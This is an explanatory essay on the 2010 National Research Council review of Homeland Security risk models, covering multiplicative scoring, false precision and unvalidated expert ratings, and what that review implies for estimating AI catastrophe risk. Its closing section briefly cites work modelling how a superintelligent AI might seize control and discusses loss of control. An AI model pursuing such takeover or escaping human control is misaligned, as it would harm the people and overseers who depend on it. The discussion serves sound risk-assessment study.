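# The 2010 National Research Council review of homeland security risk analysis and what it implies for scoring AI risk

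## What the 2010 review examined and what it found

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) was created after the attacks of September 11, 2001. It has 22 component agencies, and its duties range from counterterrorism and border control to floods, earthquakes and pandemics. Its leaders committed it early on to risk analysis, which means estimating how likely each danger is and how much harm it would do, and using those estimates to inform spending and planning. In the Consolidated Appropriations Act of 2008, Congress asked for an outside assessment of how well DHS did this, which led to the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010).

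The council was the operating arm of the National Academies, private nonprofit bodies that advise the federal government on science. In October 2008 it appointed a committee with technical, policy and social science members, under John Ahearne of Duke University. The full committee met five times over 15 months, and smaller groups made 11 site visits. DHS itself paid for the study, as the National Research Council disclosed, and two members resigned along the way because of ties to the department: one began research with DHS funding, and the other later took a job in its risk office. Under the contract the committee had five tasks:

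1. Evaluate the quality of the department's approach to estimating risk, and its use of the estimates in management, planning and grant-making, by reviewing a sample of models.
2. Assess whether the methods could represent risks across all the department's work, from terrorism to natural disasters.
3. Assess whether the methods could support the department's decisions.
4. Review whether the department could feasibly build integrated risk analyses, which combine different kinds of risk into one measure on a common scale.
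5. Recommend improvements, including ways to validate the analyses.

DHS counted about 60 risk models and processes in its own use. The committee heard briefings on about a dozen and examined six closely. It looked for methods that were reasonably mature, had some documentation and served a major purpose, so its unfavorable findings were about methods past the prototype stage, except for one coordination framework still in draft.

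### The terms of the assessment

DHS analysts broke risk into three parts. Threat (T) is the chance that a harmful event occurs or someone launches an attack. Vulnerability (V) is the chance that defences fail against it, and consequence (C) is the harm that follows. Risk is some function of the three, and the simplest version multiplies them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a river has a 1 percent chance each year of reaching a dangerous height, the levee has a 20 percent chance of failing at that height, and failure would cost $500 million. The product is an expected loss of $1 million a year.

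The committee accepted breaking any kind of risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence. For terrorism, it rejected simply multiplying the three terms, because attackers look for weak targets and the terms therefore depend on one another.

Verification and validation were the most important checks in judging the models. Verification establishes that a model computes what its designers intend. Validation compares a model's results with what happens in the world, often by checking its predictions against past events. Where data are lacking, analysts use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities or ratings from specialists. A model that relies heavily on these judgements can still pass verification if its software calculates correctly. Validation is harder because it requires events to compare the results with.

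### Why the natural-hazard models passed

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), the part of DHS that handles disasters, draws the flood maps used by the National Flood Insurance Program. The committee used this work as its main example of natural-hazard analysis.

The threat in a flood analysis is the river's discharge, the volume of water it carries per unit of time. Hydrologists use stream gauge readings to estimate the chance that discharge will exceed a given level in any year. A gauge record may cover only 50 to 100 years, which is far too short to estimate reliably a flood that comes once in a thousand years. So analysts also infer ancient flows from traces in the landscape, and they often combine the two using Bayesian statistics, which updates prior information as data come in.

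Engineers estimate vulnerability to flooding mostly from physics. They use a hydraulic model to convert a discharge into a water height, then estimate the probability that a levee will hold water of that height. Where there is no levee, they only need to determine whether the water reaches the building. Levees can fail in two ways, and both occurred in New Orleans during Hurricane Katrina. In some parts of the city the surge rose over the levees, and in others the levees collapsed at water levels below those they were built for, because the soil under them was weaker than engineers had expected.

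For consequences, analysts take data from past floods that relate the depth of water to the damage it does, and apply them to records of what stands on the floodplain. At every step the National Research Council could list both the uncertainty that analysts routinely handle and the deeper kind that they handle less well:

| Step | What analysts estimate | Routine uncertainty | Deeper uncertainty |
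|---|---|---|---|
| Threat: flood frequency | Yearly chance of a given discharge | Statistical error in the streamflow equations | Development in the watershed, climate change |
| Vulnerability: river height | Height of the water at that discharge | Parameters of the height model | Channels that shift during extreme floods |
| Vulnerability: levee | Chance that the levee holds | Soil under the foundations | Future maintenance |
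| Consequence | Property losses for a flood of a given extent | Imprecise data on depth and damage | New building that flood protection attracts |

Floods also recur often enough to test the predictions. Once FEMA has mapped a community, anyone can count the later floods in each zone and compare the count with the map. According to the National Research Council, hundreds of doctoral theses and the events themselves have given researchers many ways to validate natural-hazard models. The standard earthquake model dates from 1968. Each of its components rests on statistics or physics, and researchers have identified and studied the model's main limitations.

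Mature assessments of natural and industrial hazards are still commonly uncertain by a factor of 3 to 10, or even more. In the invented example above, a factor of 3 in either direction would put the expected loss between about $330,000 and $3 million a year. The committee accepted such ranges because analysts could identify and quantify the uncertainty. It judged the models for earthquakes, floods and hurricanes to be near the state of the art and well suited to near-term decisions.

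The review found limitations even in the natural-hazard models. Only about 20 river floods in the United States had killed ten or more people since 1900, so there was little data for checking a model of fatalities. The models also left out most social disruption, such as lost housing and damaged trust.

Some natural hazards look much more like terrorism. The National Research Council described the delta of the Sacramento and San Joaquin rivers, east of San Francisco, where a large earthquake would probably breach many kilometres of fragile levees. Salt water could then force the closure of intakes that carry 60 percent of the Los Angeles region's fresh water, possibly for nine months. Nothing like it has happened, so no adequate record exists. It seems fair to conclude that the natural hazard models passed the review because they drew on repeated events and known physics, which are not available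 for every natural hazard.

### Infrastructure, TRAM and the integrated framework

DHS produces threat, vulnerability and consequence analyses for critical infrastructure such as dams, chemical plants and communications. The National Research Council committee thought these analyses "might be useful but certainly can be improved," and asked for better documentation, validation and outside peer review.

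The Terrorism Risk Assessment and Management tool (TRAM) is software that helps transport agencies rank the risks to their assets, using ratings from specialists. The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey had used it for about a decade and was pleased with it. The committee valued the discipline the tool imposed but objected to its unjustified complexity and lack of validation.

The Integrated Risk Management Framework was a set of common rules and vocabulary for the whole department, not a model. DHS had released an interim draft in January 2009, borrowing from how large companies coordinate risk management across their divisions. The committee thought it was heading in the right direction but had seen no improvement in risk analysis that could be credited to the framework. The committee also advised DHS against trying to put all its risks on one scale.

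### The grant formula

In 2008 FEMA awarded more than 6,000 homeland security grants worth over $7 billion. Five programmes, covering more than half of the agency's grant money, used some form of risk analysis to help divide it.

Congress defined who could apply and guaranteed every state a minimum amount from the programme of grants to states. It let FEMA choose the formula for risk, but required FEMA to treat risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence. The consequence term had to reflect population, economic effects, military facilities and critical infrastructure.

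FEMA set vulnerability at 1.0 for every applicant because it had neither the staff nor the time to study each one. Taken literally, a value of 1.0 means that defences always fail, but in practice it removed vulnerability from the calculation, since multiplying by 1 changes nothing. Threat covered only foreign terrorist groups and those they inspired. In most programmes, threat counted for 20 percent of the total and consequence for 80 percent. In some programmes meant to prepare for several kinds of hazard, threat counted for 10 percent and consequence for 90 percent.

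If the weights apply to a simple sum on a 100-point scale, the threat term could change a city's score by at most 20 points, while the consequence term could change it by 80. Population dominated the consequence term, so the formula roughly used population as a stand-in for risk.

The committee called the programmes reasonably executed given the political and practical constraints, and FEMA staff reported that recipients found the population-based approximation relatively acceptable. Population is at least easy to check. But the weights appeared to be ad hoc, no technical experts outside DHS had reviewed them, and it was unclear whether FEMA had ever tested how much the results depended on them. The committee asked FEMA to have outside experts review the weights and to say openly that population density mainly determined who got the money.

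### The bioterrorism assessment

The sharpest dispute concerned the Biological Threat Risk Assessment (BTRA). A presidential directive of 2004 required DHS to assess biological threats every two years, and the contractor Battelle Memorial Institute carried out the first assessment in 2006. It covered 28 agents: 27 natural pathogens and one drug-resistant strain of anthrax. (The 2010 committee gave the number as 29.)

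The model centered on a 17-stage event tree, a diagram of successive branching points. The tree began with how often a terrorist group starts an attack and ran through the choice of target and agent, production, transport and possible interception, ending with detection. Experts supplied a probability for each branch, and multiplying the probabilities along a path gave the probability of that scenario. Separate models estimated the casualties. The final output was a ranking of the agents by risk.

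In 2006, DHS commissioned the National Academies to review this work. A different committee, led by Gregory Parnell of the US Military Academy, wrote the National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008). The committee advised against using the BTRA in its current form to assess biological, chemical or radioactive threats, and said it "should not be used as a basis for decision making" until DHS had corrected its deficiencies.

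Five members explained why in a commentary, *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). Their main objection was that the model treated terrorists' decisions as chance events, like earthquakes or equipment failures, with probabilities that experts could assign beforehand. They wanted models that take the terrorists' objectives as given and work out which attack would best serve those objectives. They also found that the disease models were more detailed than clinical data could support, that the underlying mathematics contained errors, and that the assessment offered little help in choosing between countermeasures.

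DHS had already contested a draft at length. In the Department of Homeland Security's *DHS S&T Technical Review of NRC Draft Report* (2008), officials accepted many of the suggestions for improvement but rejected the advice to stop using the results. Their main points were these:

- The intelligence analysts who supplied the probabilities had already taken terrorists' aims and reasoning into account, and specialists disagreed about whether probabilistic methods suit terrorism.
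- The proposed replacement assumed that terrorists know which choices will do the most harm, which even the US government, with its own simulations, could not always predict.
- Of the alleged mathematical errors, only one was real. It had no effect on the results, because these showed each agent's share of the total risk and the mistake cancelled out.
- The committee had examined a disease model proposed for the 2008 update. The 2006 assessment had used that type of model for only 6 of its 28 agents.
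- The same committee's interim report had called the method "adequate but incomplete," and little of the later criticism rested on new information.

Outsiders can hardly settle the dispute over the mathematics, because the 2006 assessment was secret and, as DHS noted, even the peer reviewers of the 2008 report could not read that assessment. The point about the replacement models is a good one, since they also need facts about terrorists' beliefs that are very hard to get.

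DHS also cited a second, simpler analysis that had confirmed 75 to 80 percent of the priorities. This is some evidence that the ranking did not depend on one piece of software, but it is not validation, because two models in the same assessment can rest on the same mistaken assumptions about terrorists' goals or abilities.

In October 2008 the Department of Homeland Security (2008) promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in later updates. Parnell and colleagues thought none of the changes in the 2008 version would alter their committee's findings.

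The 2010 committee agreed with the critics. DHS said it was addressing most of the recommendations, but the committee found the response incremental. Even with the planned changes, the model would still need more expert estimates than the small pool of specialists could justify, and would still represent intelligent adversaries with estimated probabilities. Only Battelle could run the model, and the committee did not know how anyone could validate it. The National Research Council acknowledged drawing heavily on the 2008 report, so the committee's agreement is only partly independent.

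The newer evidence came from the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), the biodefence office of the Department of Health and Human Services. BARDA buys vaccines and drugs against biological attack and was one of the main intended users of the BTRA. The department declined to rely on the 2006 and 2008 assessments, a chemical assessment, or a combined one.

According to the National Research Council, BARDA mainly complained that DHS had sent only a document, without the software or the main input data, so staff could not change an assumption and see how the results changed. For example, they wanted to group all the attacks whose victims would need respiratory care, because one set of preparations could work for several agents. The chemical assessment did not state how much agent an aerosol release contained. When staff objected that the consequence models were growing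 too complicated, they were told that simplifications were several years away. One staff member said that with the database and intermediate results the department could make "much better decisions."

A DHS representative replied that other customers were satisfied, naming the Food and Drug Administration, the Department of Defense and the White House Homeland Security Council. The committee did not think this justified dismissing the health department's concerns. Neither side's testimony is strong evidence about whether the rankings were right, because customers can be satisfied without checking the numbers against attacks, and BARDA mostly objected that it could not see or adjust the workings. That objection still gave BARDA good reason to look elsewhere, since it had to decide which drugs to stockpile.

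### The main conclusion

The committee found the basic framework of threat, vulnerability and consequence sound, but called DHS's implementation of it "in many cases seriously deficient." Its primary conclusion was that, except for natural disaster preparedness, it had found no DHS risk analyses that were "yet adequate for supporting DHS decision making, because their validity and reliability are untested." Nor was DHS yet clearly on course to develop reliable methods for anything other than natural disasters, the committee said. It advised placing only low confidence in most of the department's risk analyses until the deficiencies were fixed.

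The committee found that the models were untested, but it did not show that the BTRA had ranked the wrong pathogens highest or that TRAM had identified the wrong assets for the Port Authority. Showing either would have required the comparison with real events that the models lacked. Some of the rankings may have been roughly right, but neither DHS nor the committee could tell which.

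## Why the committee distrusted the terrorism scores

The committee accepted the framework R = f(T, V, C), which leaves open how threat, vulnerability and consequence combine. DHS tended to prefer R = T × V × C, and its 2009 grant guidance defined risk as this product. The National Research Council pointed out that DHS analysts multiplied the terms in some applications and added them in others, so nobody could compare the results. But the committee would have rejected the product for terrorism even if everyone had used it consistently.

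### Attackers respond to defences

Multiplication works when the threat does not depend on vulnerability or consequences. The condition of a levee has no effect on how much rain falls. But terrorists are more likely to attack a site when it becomes more vulnerable. They can also wait until an attack would do the most harm. The same attack might kill a few people or thousands, depending on the wind.

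Risk analysts had known about this problem for decades. The National Research Council quoted a 1976 warning from Norman Rasmussen, who had led the US government's study of reactor accidents. His study treated failures as basically random, an assumption he said would not hold for deliberate human action.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the error can be. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance each year that a group attacks one of two sites, and that it picks the site where it expects to do more damage. A successful attack on either would cost $500 million. Site A's defences fail 80 percent of the time and site B's fail 60 percent, so the group prefers A. A's owner then improves its defences until they fail only 20 percent of the time.

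| Situation | Target | Calculation | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before hardening | A | 0.10 × 0.8 × $500 million | $40 million |
| A hardened, threat held fixed | A | 0.10 × 0.2 × $500 million | $10 million |
| A hardened, group switches | B | 0.10 × 0.6 × $500 million | $30 million |

An analyst who holds the threat fixed will report a saving of $30 million a year, but the real saving is $10 million because the group moves to site B. The owner could have saved as much by stopping at a failure rate of 60 percent, where the two sites are equally attractive to the group. Any spending on A beyond that point was wasted unless somebody also protected B.

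The fixed-threat calculation would instead understate the benefit of the stronger defences if there were no site B and those defences led the group to give up four times out of five. The chance of an attack would then fall to 2 percent and the expected loss to $2 million. The National Research Council described how analysts overstate the value of defences when they ignore switching and understate it when they ignore deterrence.

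An analyst could still use the product by re-estimating the threat to each site after every change in the defences. The committee agreed that, in principle, probabilities that capture these dependencies can still be multiplied. But most of the work would then be predicting how the attacker will respond, and the formula doesn't include a way to do that.

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what an opponent does, is one way to predict where an attacker will strike. JASON's *Rare Events* (2009), a study by a group of scientists who advise the Department of Defense, describes a simple case. A defender with a fixed budget protects the most valuable target until it is no more attractive than the second, then protects both equally until they match the third, and so on until the money runs out. The attacker then has no reason to prefer any one of the defended targets. So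 the better the defender allocates the budget, the harder it is to predict where the attack will come.

This result requires both sides to value the targets the same way. JASON found that when they do not, the defender still has some influence over which target the attacker chooses. But protecting the attacker's favorite target too heavily can backfire, because the attacker may turn to one the defender cares about more. The calculation depends on knowing what the attacker values, and there is little evidence about that.

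### The vulnerability index and the fences

False precision means stating a number to more digits than the evidence can support. The committee's clearest example came from the Regional Resiliency Assessment Projects, in which DHS assessed clusters of infrastructure such as New York City's bridges or Chicago's financial district.

Specialists rated and weighted security features such as fences, gates, parking and access control to produce a Protective Measure Index. DHS calculated separate values for physical security, security forces and security management, and averaged them to get one figure for each facility. It then averaged the facilities' figures to get a Regional Vulnerability Index, stated to four significant figures.

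DHS showed the committee a demonstration for downtown Chicago, using made-up data. The index rose from 52.48 to 68.78 after a set of security improvements, which DHS presented as "a 31.06 percent decrease in vulnerability."

The index had risen 31.06 percent, from 52.48 to 68.78. Despite its name, it apparently measured protection, and a 31 percent rise in protection is not the same as a 31 percent fall in vulnerability. If vulnerability is 100 minus the index, it fell from 47.52 to 31.22, or by 34 percent. If it is inversely proportional to the index, it fell by 24 percent. The National Research Council could not tell whether the 31 percent figure meant that expected yearly losses had dropped from, say, $1 billion to $690 million, or expected casualties from 1,000 to 690. It also could not tell how threat and consequence entered the calculation, if they did at all.

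The committee also tested what an error of 20 percent in each number would do. The first index could then be as high as 63 and the second as low as 55, which would reverse their order. This is an extreme case that requires the first score to be too low and the second too high. If the two errors were independent, and every value within 20 percent were equally likely, the order would reverse only about 5 percent of the time. If the specialists were too generous both times, it would not reverse. The size of the improvement is much less certain than its direction. With errors of up to 20 percent, the true change in the index could be anything from a fall of 13 percent to a near doubling, so the digits after the decimal point are meaningless.

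A separate briefing showed how little the underlying ratings meant. A high metal fence with barbed wire had a Protective Measure Index of 71, and a six-foot wooden fence had 13. Nobody from DHS could say whether the ratio of 71 to 13 meant anything for vulnerability, yet the presenters went on to compare other security measures on the same scale.

Most people would agree that the metal fence is better, but saying it is five and a half times better requires evidence, such as how long each fence delays an intruder. Averages and percentage changes also require such evidence because they depend on the distances between ratings, so the 31.06 percent figure has the same problem as the fence ratings.

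### How TRAM built its scores

TRAM, the transport agencies' software, had more steps and more ratings. It began with how critical each asset was to the agency, then took up the threat, the asset's vulnerability, the ability to respond and recover, and the impact of each kind of attack. The last step combined these into a diagram of likelihood against consequence. Specialists supplied judgements at nearly every stage:

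| Quantity | What specialists rated | Scale | How TRAM combined the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticality | Effect of an attack on casualties, business continuity, the economy and other factors | 0 to 10, with weights of 1 to 5 | Multiply each rating by its weight, then add |
| Target value | Appeal to terrorists, such as casualties and symbolic importance | 1 to 5, with weights | Multiply each rating by its weight, then add |
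| Target attractiveness | Deterrence, such as apparent security | Ratings with weights | Multiply the weighted deterrence sum by the target value |
| Vulnerability | Access control, detection and interdiction | 0.0 to 1.0 | Multiply the three |
| Response capability | Staffing, training, equipment, planning, exercises and organization | 0.0 to 1.0 | Multiply the six |

Specialists might rate a hypothetical railway station at 4 for potential casualties, with a weight of 5, at 3 for economic importance, with a weight of 3, and at 5 for symbolic importance, with a weight of 2. Its target value would be (4 × 5) + (3 × 3) + (5 × 2) = 39. If its weighted ratings for deterrence added up to 14, with higher numbers meaning weaker deterrence, its target attractiveness would be 39 × 14 = 546.

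If another specialist rates casualties at 3 instead of 4 and takes one point off a deterrence factor with a weight of 4, the score falls by 38 percent, to 34 × 10 = 340. At the committee's first meeting, TRAM's developers presented attractiveness numbers to three significant figures and overall threat ratings to four.

Multiplying uncertain fractions also magnifies small differences between them. The committee thought a specialist's choice between 0.5 and 0.6 must be fairly arbitrary when estimating, for example, the chance of detecting an attack. But if all three vulnerability factors are 0.6 instead of 0.5, their product rises from 0.125 to 0.216, an increase of 73 percent. An agency that rates itself 0.9 on all six emergency response factors scores 0.53, and one that rates itself 0.8 on all six scores 0.26.

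These examples assume that all the errors are in the same direction. Independent errors would partly cancel, and three typical errors of 20 percent would usually combine into one of about 35 percent. But local emergency services rated their own capabilities, and an organization that overrates its training probably overrates its planning too.

TRAM's contractors told the committee that they could estimate the uncertainty in the results. They normally interpreted these estimates themselves and did not show them to the tool's users, because they believed decision makers did not want them. The National Research Council concluded that specialists were unlikely to have enough experience to estimate so many factors and weights reliably, and called the complexity "unsupportable."

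### Face validation and the Port Authority

When committee members visited the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, they asked the contractors whether anyone had validated TRAM. The contractors said it had undergone "face validation." This meant that either specialists had seen no counterintuitive results from the model or the developers had adjusted it to prevent the ones specialists saw.

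Face validation can catch gross errors, such as ranking an empty car park above a major tunnel. The committee called this feedback useful but incomplete. The specialists who judge the results share a background with those who supply the ratings, and may share their mistakes. Adjusting a model whenever its results surprise people also removes results that might have shown them their mistakes. JASON recommended asking whether a model meant to give experts insight can produce counterintuitive results, or whether its assumptions build in the expected answer. Judging by the contractors' account, TRAM would do badly on this test.

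The committee still saw value in the tool beyond the discipline it imposed on staff. The relative rankings appeared useful for thinking about a set of risks and how different protective measures would change them. Port Authority leaders also said that following a recognized method gave them an advantage in legal liability.

The Port Authority could cite one success. DHS helped it run a computer simulation of a bomb blast at an asset it wanted to protect, and the results indicated more severe damage than the authority's engineers had expected. The TRAM team then developed several combinations of structural reinforcement and physical security, and estimated how much each would reduce the risk. The authority's leaders chose one that fitted their budget and their tolerance for risk.

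This is decent evidence that structured analysis can improve a decision, but weaker evidence for TRAM's scores. The finding that showed the engineers were wrong came from the blast simulation, and blast effects are among the better understood parts of terrorism risk. The authority had also decided beforehand which asset to worry about, so the choice did not depend on knowing the probability of an attack.

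### Why the committee opposed a single scale

DHS wanted to go further and compare all its risks with each other. The next version of TRAM was to put accidents and natural hazards on the same scale as terrorism. A 2009 DHS working paper concluded that analysts could compare terrorism with natural hazards, although it conceded that using the same scale might be a problem. Its evidence was an informal poll of risk analysts who had chosen to take part.

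The National Research Council committee recommended comparative risk analysis over this kind of integrated analysis. In a comparative analysis, analysts set the risks side by side and leave each in its own measures. They might list a flood's expected yearly damage, with a range, next to the casualties in several attack scenarios whose probabilities nobody can estimate well. The committee ruled out an integrated assessment of the whole portfolio "at this time."

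One reason the committee distrusted the scores was that analysts can estimate the probability of a flood from gauge records, but must rely largely on judgement for the probability of an attack, which changes as the attacker learns. Putting both on a common scale would make them look equally reliable.

The committee also distrusted the scores because different kinds of harm are hard to convert to a common scale. In assessments that count only deaths and financial losses, terrorism tends to rank well below natural hazards and accidents. The bombing of the federal building in Oklahoma City killed 168 people in 1995, and a five-day heat wave in Chicago killed about 600 the same year, but far more Americans remember the bombing. The National Research Council thought that quantitative assessments could not capture such social effects. It also cited Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result in economics,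 to argue that there is no single correct way to combine the priorities of people who weigh harms differently. Choosing the weights is therefore a political decision, which a single score tends to hide.

Banks combine their risks into one measure, economic capital, which is the amount of money a firm needs to survive very bad outcomes. They can do this because their risks are all ultimately financial. DHS had no equivalent measure. Most companies outside finance use several measures, such as the time needed to restore operations and the number of extra staff required.

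DHS still had to divide its budget. The committee said leaders should make the broad split openly, as a policy decision, and use analysis within each part. It was more optimistic about comparing protective measures than about comparing dangers. Hospitals, laboratories and trained epidemiologists help in a flu pandemic as well as in a biological attack, so analysts can study the benefits of such spending across several hazards without first deciding which hazard is worst.

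### Whether anyone can validate a model of rare attacks

The committee drew on JASON for the most pessimistic view of prediction. The Department of Defense had asked the group whether scientific models could anticipate catastrophic terrorism, including attacks with weapons of mass destruction. JASON answered that nobody can validate a predictive model of rare events that have not happened, and that "unvalidated models cannot be relied upon."

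JASON did show how someone might estimate the chance of a very deadly attack. Aaron Clauset and colleagues had earlier found that deaths in terrorist attacks roughly follow a power law, a pattern in which attacks become rarer at a steady rate as the number of deaths rises. In their data for 1968 to 2006, an attack with ten times the deaths was about 240 times less likely. JASON combined this pattern with a rate of about 240 deadly attacks a year and calculated a 7 percent chance of another attack on the scale of September 11 somewhere in the world in the next ten years.

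It then used its own number as a lesson in caution:

- The calculation requires the rate of attacks to stay constant, which is doubtful.
- The pattern mixes bombs, firearms and other weapons that have different distributions.
- Past data contain no information about kinds of attack that have never occurred, such as a terrorist nuclear explosion.
- The result gives no indication of who will attack, or where.

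There is also very little data on the largest attacks. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2012) notes that September 11 killed nearly six times as many people as the next largest attack. Seismologists similarly extrapolate from small earthquakes to large ones, but they can also draw on fault maps and an understanding of the physics.

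JASON recommended working on smaller, well-defined pieces of the problem that researchers can test, and the National Research Council found that DHS had missed chances to do so. DHS modelers had projected the economic damage from Hurricane Ike around Houston but never compared the projection with what happened. They explained that the storm had taken a different track from the one in the model, but they could have run the model again with the actual track. They had also modeled a flu outbreak without checking the results against ordinary flu seasons. Such tests would show whether the consequence models deserve any trust, though not how likely an attack is.

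The committee was also less strict than JASON about estimates that nobody can test. It thought carefully built, well-documented estimates still had value when historical data were scarce, as long as analysts described the uncertainty.

### The remedies and DHS's later record

Most of the committee's remedies were ordinary scientific practice. It told DHS to document every model, including the mathematics and simple worked examples, and to have outside experts review them, with security clearances where necessary. When the committee had asked for documentation of the risk calculations behind the grants, DHS offered only the name of a person to contact. The committee also wanted DHS to verify and validate its models, or at least to run sensitivity analyses, which test how much the results change when the inputs do. It said DHS should not use models that failed outside review and should openly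 state large uncertainties about threats. DHS had often handled those uncertainties by giving threat less weight.

The committee recommended exploring alternatives to fixed probabilities for attackers. These included game-theoretic models of attack and defence, such as JASON's simple example, and Bayesian estimates of the threat that change with new evidence about the attacker.

The National Research Council acknowledged that fully game-theoretic methods were not ready for realistically complex problems and that their assumptions were open to question. But smaller applications were already practical. Students at the Naval Postgraduate School had completed more than 100 studies of power grids, water systems and other networks, using public data and ordinary office software.

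There is little evidence of what DHS did with this advice, and it comes mostly from audits of a few programmes, which do not establish whether TRAM or the regional vulnerability index improved. *Quadrennial Homeland Security Review*, a 2011 audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the strategy review that DHS must produce every four years. It recommended that DHS look at how risk information could help set priorities, and DHS agreed. After the next strategy review, in 2014, GAO again told DHS to prioritize risks and to document its risk assessment better, according to the trade publication HSToday. Domestic Preparedness reported that in 2016 DHS asked the research organization RAND to design a method for characterizing natural and man-made risks and identifying the greatest.

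FEMA's grant formula provides the most direct check on whether the committee's advice was followed. By 2018 FEMA had added factors to better assess the vulnerability of each state and urban area, including large public events and soft targets that might attract a lone attacker. This was an improvement on giving every applicant the same vulnerability value. But GAO found that FEMA still fell short on three things the committee had asked for in 2010. FEMA had not fully documented the weights in its model or its reasons for changing them, had not done enough analysis of how changes to the model could affect the scores, and had not arranged an independent outside review.

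## The case for reading the review as a warning about AI risk scores

The comparison between the 2010 review and attempts to score AI risk rests on similarity rather than on a documented pattern of citation. The nearest link is a citation in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016), which maps how an AI far more intelligent than humans might seize control. The paper uses fault trees, which are diagrams of the combinations of failures that lead to a given outcome. It cites a DHS method as an earlier use of fault trees but does not cite the review.

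The argument from likeness has four premises:

1. AI catastrophes have few or no past cases to check a model against.
2. People adapt to the tests, and AI systems may adapt to them too.
3. The numbers come from chains of expert judgement.
4. Scores that nobody has validated should not drive decisions.

### Few or no past cases

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor ask how a forecaster could justify a probability of human extinction from AI to a skeptic. One way is to count similar past events, as car insurers do. Forecasters have tried comparing AI to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

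Forecasters can also estimate a risk from a theory. This works for asteroids because astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts, know how frequency falls with size, and can estimate how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. For AI, some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI needs by assuming that it matches the brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider these estimates far less reliable than the physics of asteroids, and the estimates do not address loss of control. Without past cases or a theory, they argue, a forecaster can only guess.

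This is convincing for extinction but less so for smaller harms. Criminals already use AI in cyberattacks, so a government could compare predictions about those attacks with the outcomes. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, reported on a workshop where 22 experts discussed this kind of evidence. They found that estimates of the damage from incidents vary widely between sources, and that databases of software flaws usually do not record whether AI played a part. As attackers come to use AI routinely, analysts will also find it harder to know what the same attackers would have achieved without it.

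Better records would fix part of this, though DHS had a similar opportunity with Hurricane Ike and did not take it. Even with them, a model that predicts ordinary cybercrime well could be wrong about a catastrophe. Jackson and colleagues note that near misses, which might help connect the two, are poorly documented.

### RAND's assessment for DHS

DHS has since faced this problem directly. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires it and FEMA to coordinate an assessment of catastrophic risks over the next 30 years, and they turned to a research center that RAND runs for the department. The result was Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, which covers six hazards. Their findings on likelihood differ greatly in kind:

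| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid about 30 metres wide | About once in 100 years | Geological record and astronomical observation |
| Asteroid about 3,000 metres wide | About once in 10 million years | The same |
| Supervolcano | About once in 15,000 years | Geological record, with gaps |
| Warming of more than 4°C | Less than 1 percent | Strong for the near term, weaker for later decades |
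| Nuclear war this century | Estimates from negligible to over 80 percent | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so |
| Severe pandemic | No single figure; human behavior raises it | Strong for natural pandemics, little for engineered ones |
| AI catastrophe | "Deeply uncertain" | Little data and little rigorous modeling |

The return periods for supervolcanic eruptions and large asteroid impacts convert easily into probabilities over the Act's 30-year horizon, but no such calculation is possible for AI. The chance of a supervolcanic eruption in that time is about 0.2 percent, and the chance of a large asteroid impact is about 3 in a million.

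The researchers did not make probabilities their main product, partly because the evidence was too thin for several of the hazards. They expected even structured expert elicitation to probably fall short for very new or poorly understood risks, and said they would have low confidence in such estimates from any source "for the foreseeable future." They also thought that comparing such different hazards mainly by probability would hide more than it revealed. Instead, they asked the same questions about each hazard: how it could unfold, what harm it would do, what people could do about it, and how good the evidence was. This approach is close to the comparative analysis that the 2010 committee recommended.

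Natural hazards differ less sharply from AI risks than the table suggests. Geologists have identified 47 supereruptions, most of them from the past 50 million years. Taken at face value, that is about one every million years, but the table's rate of one every 15,000 years is roughly 70 times higher. Willis and colleagues note that erosion and burial often destroy the traces, which presumably explains much of the gap, so the table's rate depends heavily on how scientists allow for missing evidence. Still, scientists can learn from smaller eruptions and have no sign that the largest ones work differently, while nobody can yet say the same of small and large AI failures.

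The assessment also dates from 2024. Its remark about a lack of rigorous modeling is partly out of date, because researchers have since built quantitative models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. But validation is still lacking, and in September 2026 Jackson and colleagues found no agreed standard for validating such models. GAO has recommended that DHS improve its guidance on AI risk assessments, including how to evaluate the level of risk, and lists the recommendation as open.

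### Harms that nobody has listed

Analysts must define an event before they can estimate its probability. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that for the most advanced AI, analysts cannot yet list the events that need probabilities. They contrast this with medicine, where regulators who worry that a new drug will damage the liver don't know how often it will happen, but do know what liver damage is, how to detect it and what it costs. Medicine took more than a century to develop the shared definitions and reporting systems needed to count such harms.

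Catastrophes fall into three groups: those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. Analysts who rely on the historical record see only the first group and may assume that nothing worse is possible.

Their remedy still produces numbers. One team writes detailed scenarios of AI catastrophes. A separate group of insurance underwriters, whose job is to price risks, estimates how likely each scenario is and how much it would cost. An agency combines the estimates, publishes them with the scenarios, and starts again. The mathematics comes from insurance. If N(t) catastrophes have occurred by time t, and Z₁, Z₂ and so on are the losses from each, the total loss is

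X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

In the simplest version, the expected loss per year is the yearly rate of catastrophes times the average loss.

As an invented example, suppose the team writes two scenarios. The underwriters give the first a 1 in 1,000 chance per year and a cost of $50 billion, and the second a 1 in 500 chance and a cost of $10 billion. The expected loss is $50 million plus $20 million, or $70 million a year, where the historical record alone would have given zero. But if there is a third scenario that nobody has thought of, with a 1 in 200 chance and a cost of $40 billion, the true expected loss is $270 million a year, and the published number is only about a quarter of that. Jackson and colleagues similarly report that many current methods may give only a lower bound on risk, which is a poor basis for declaring a system safe.

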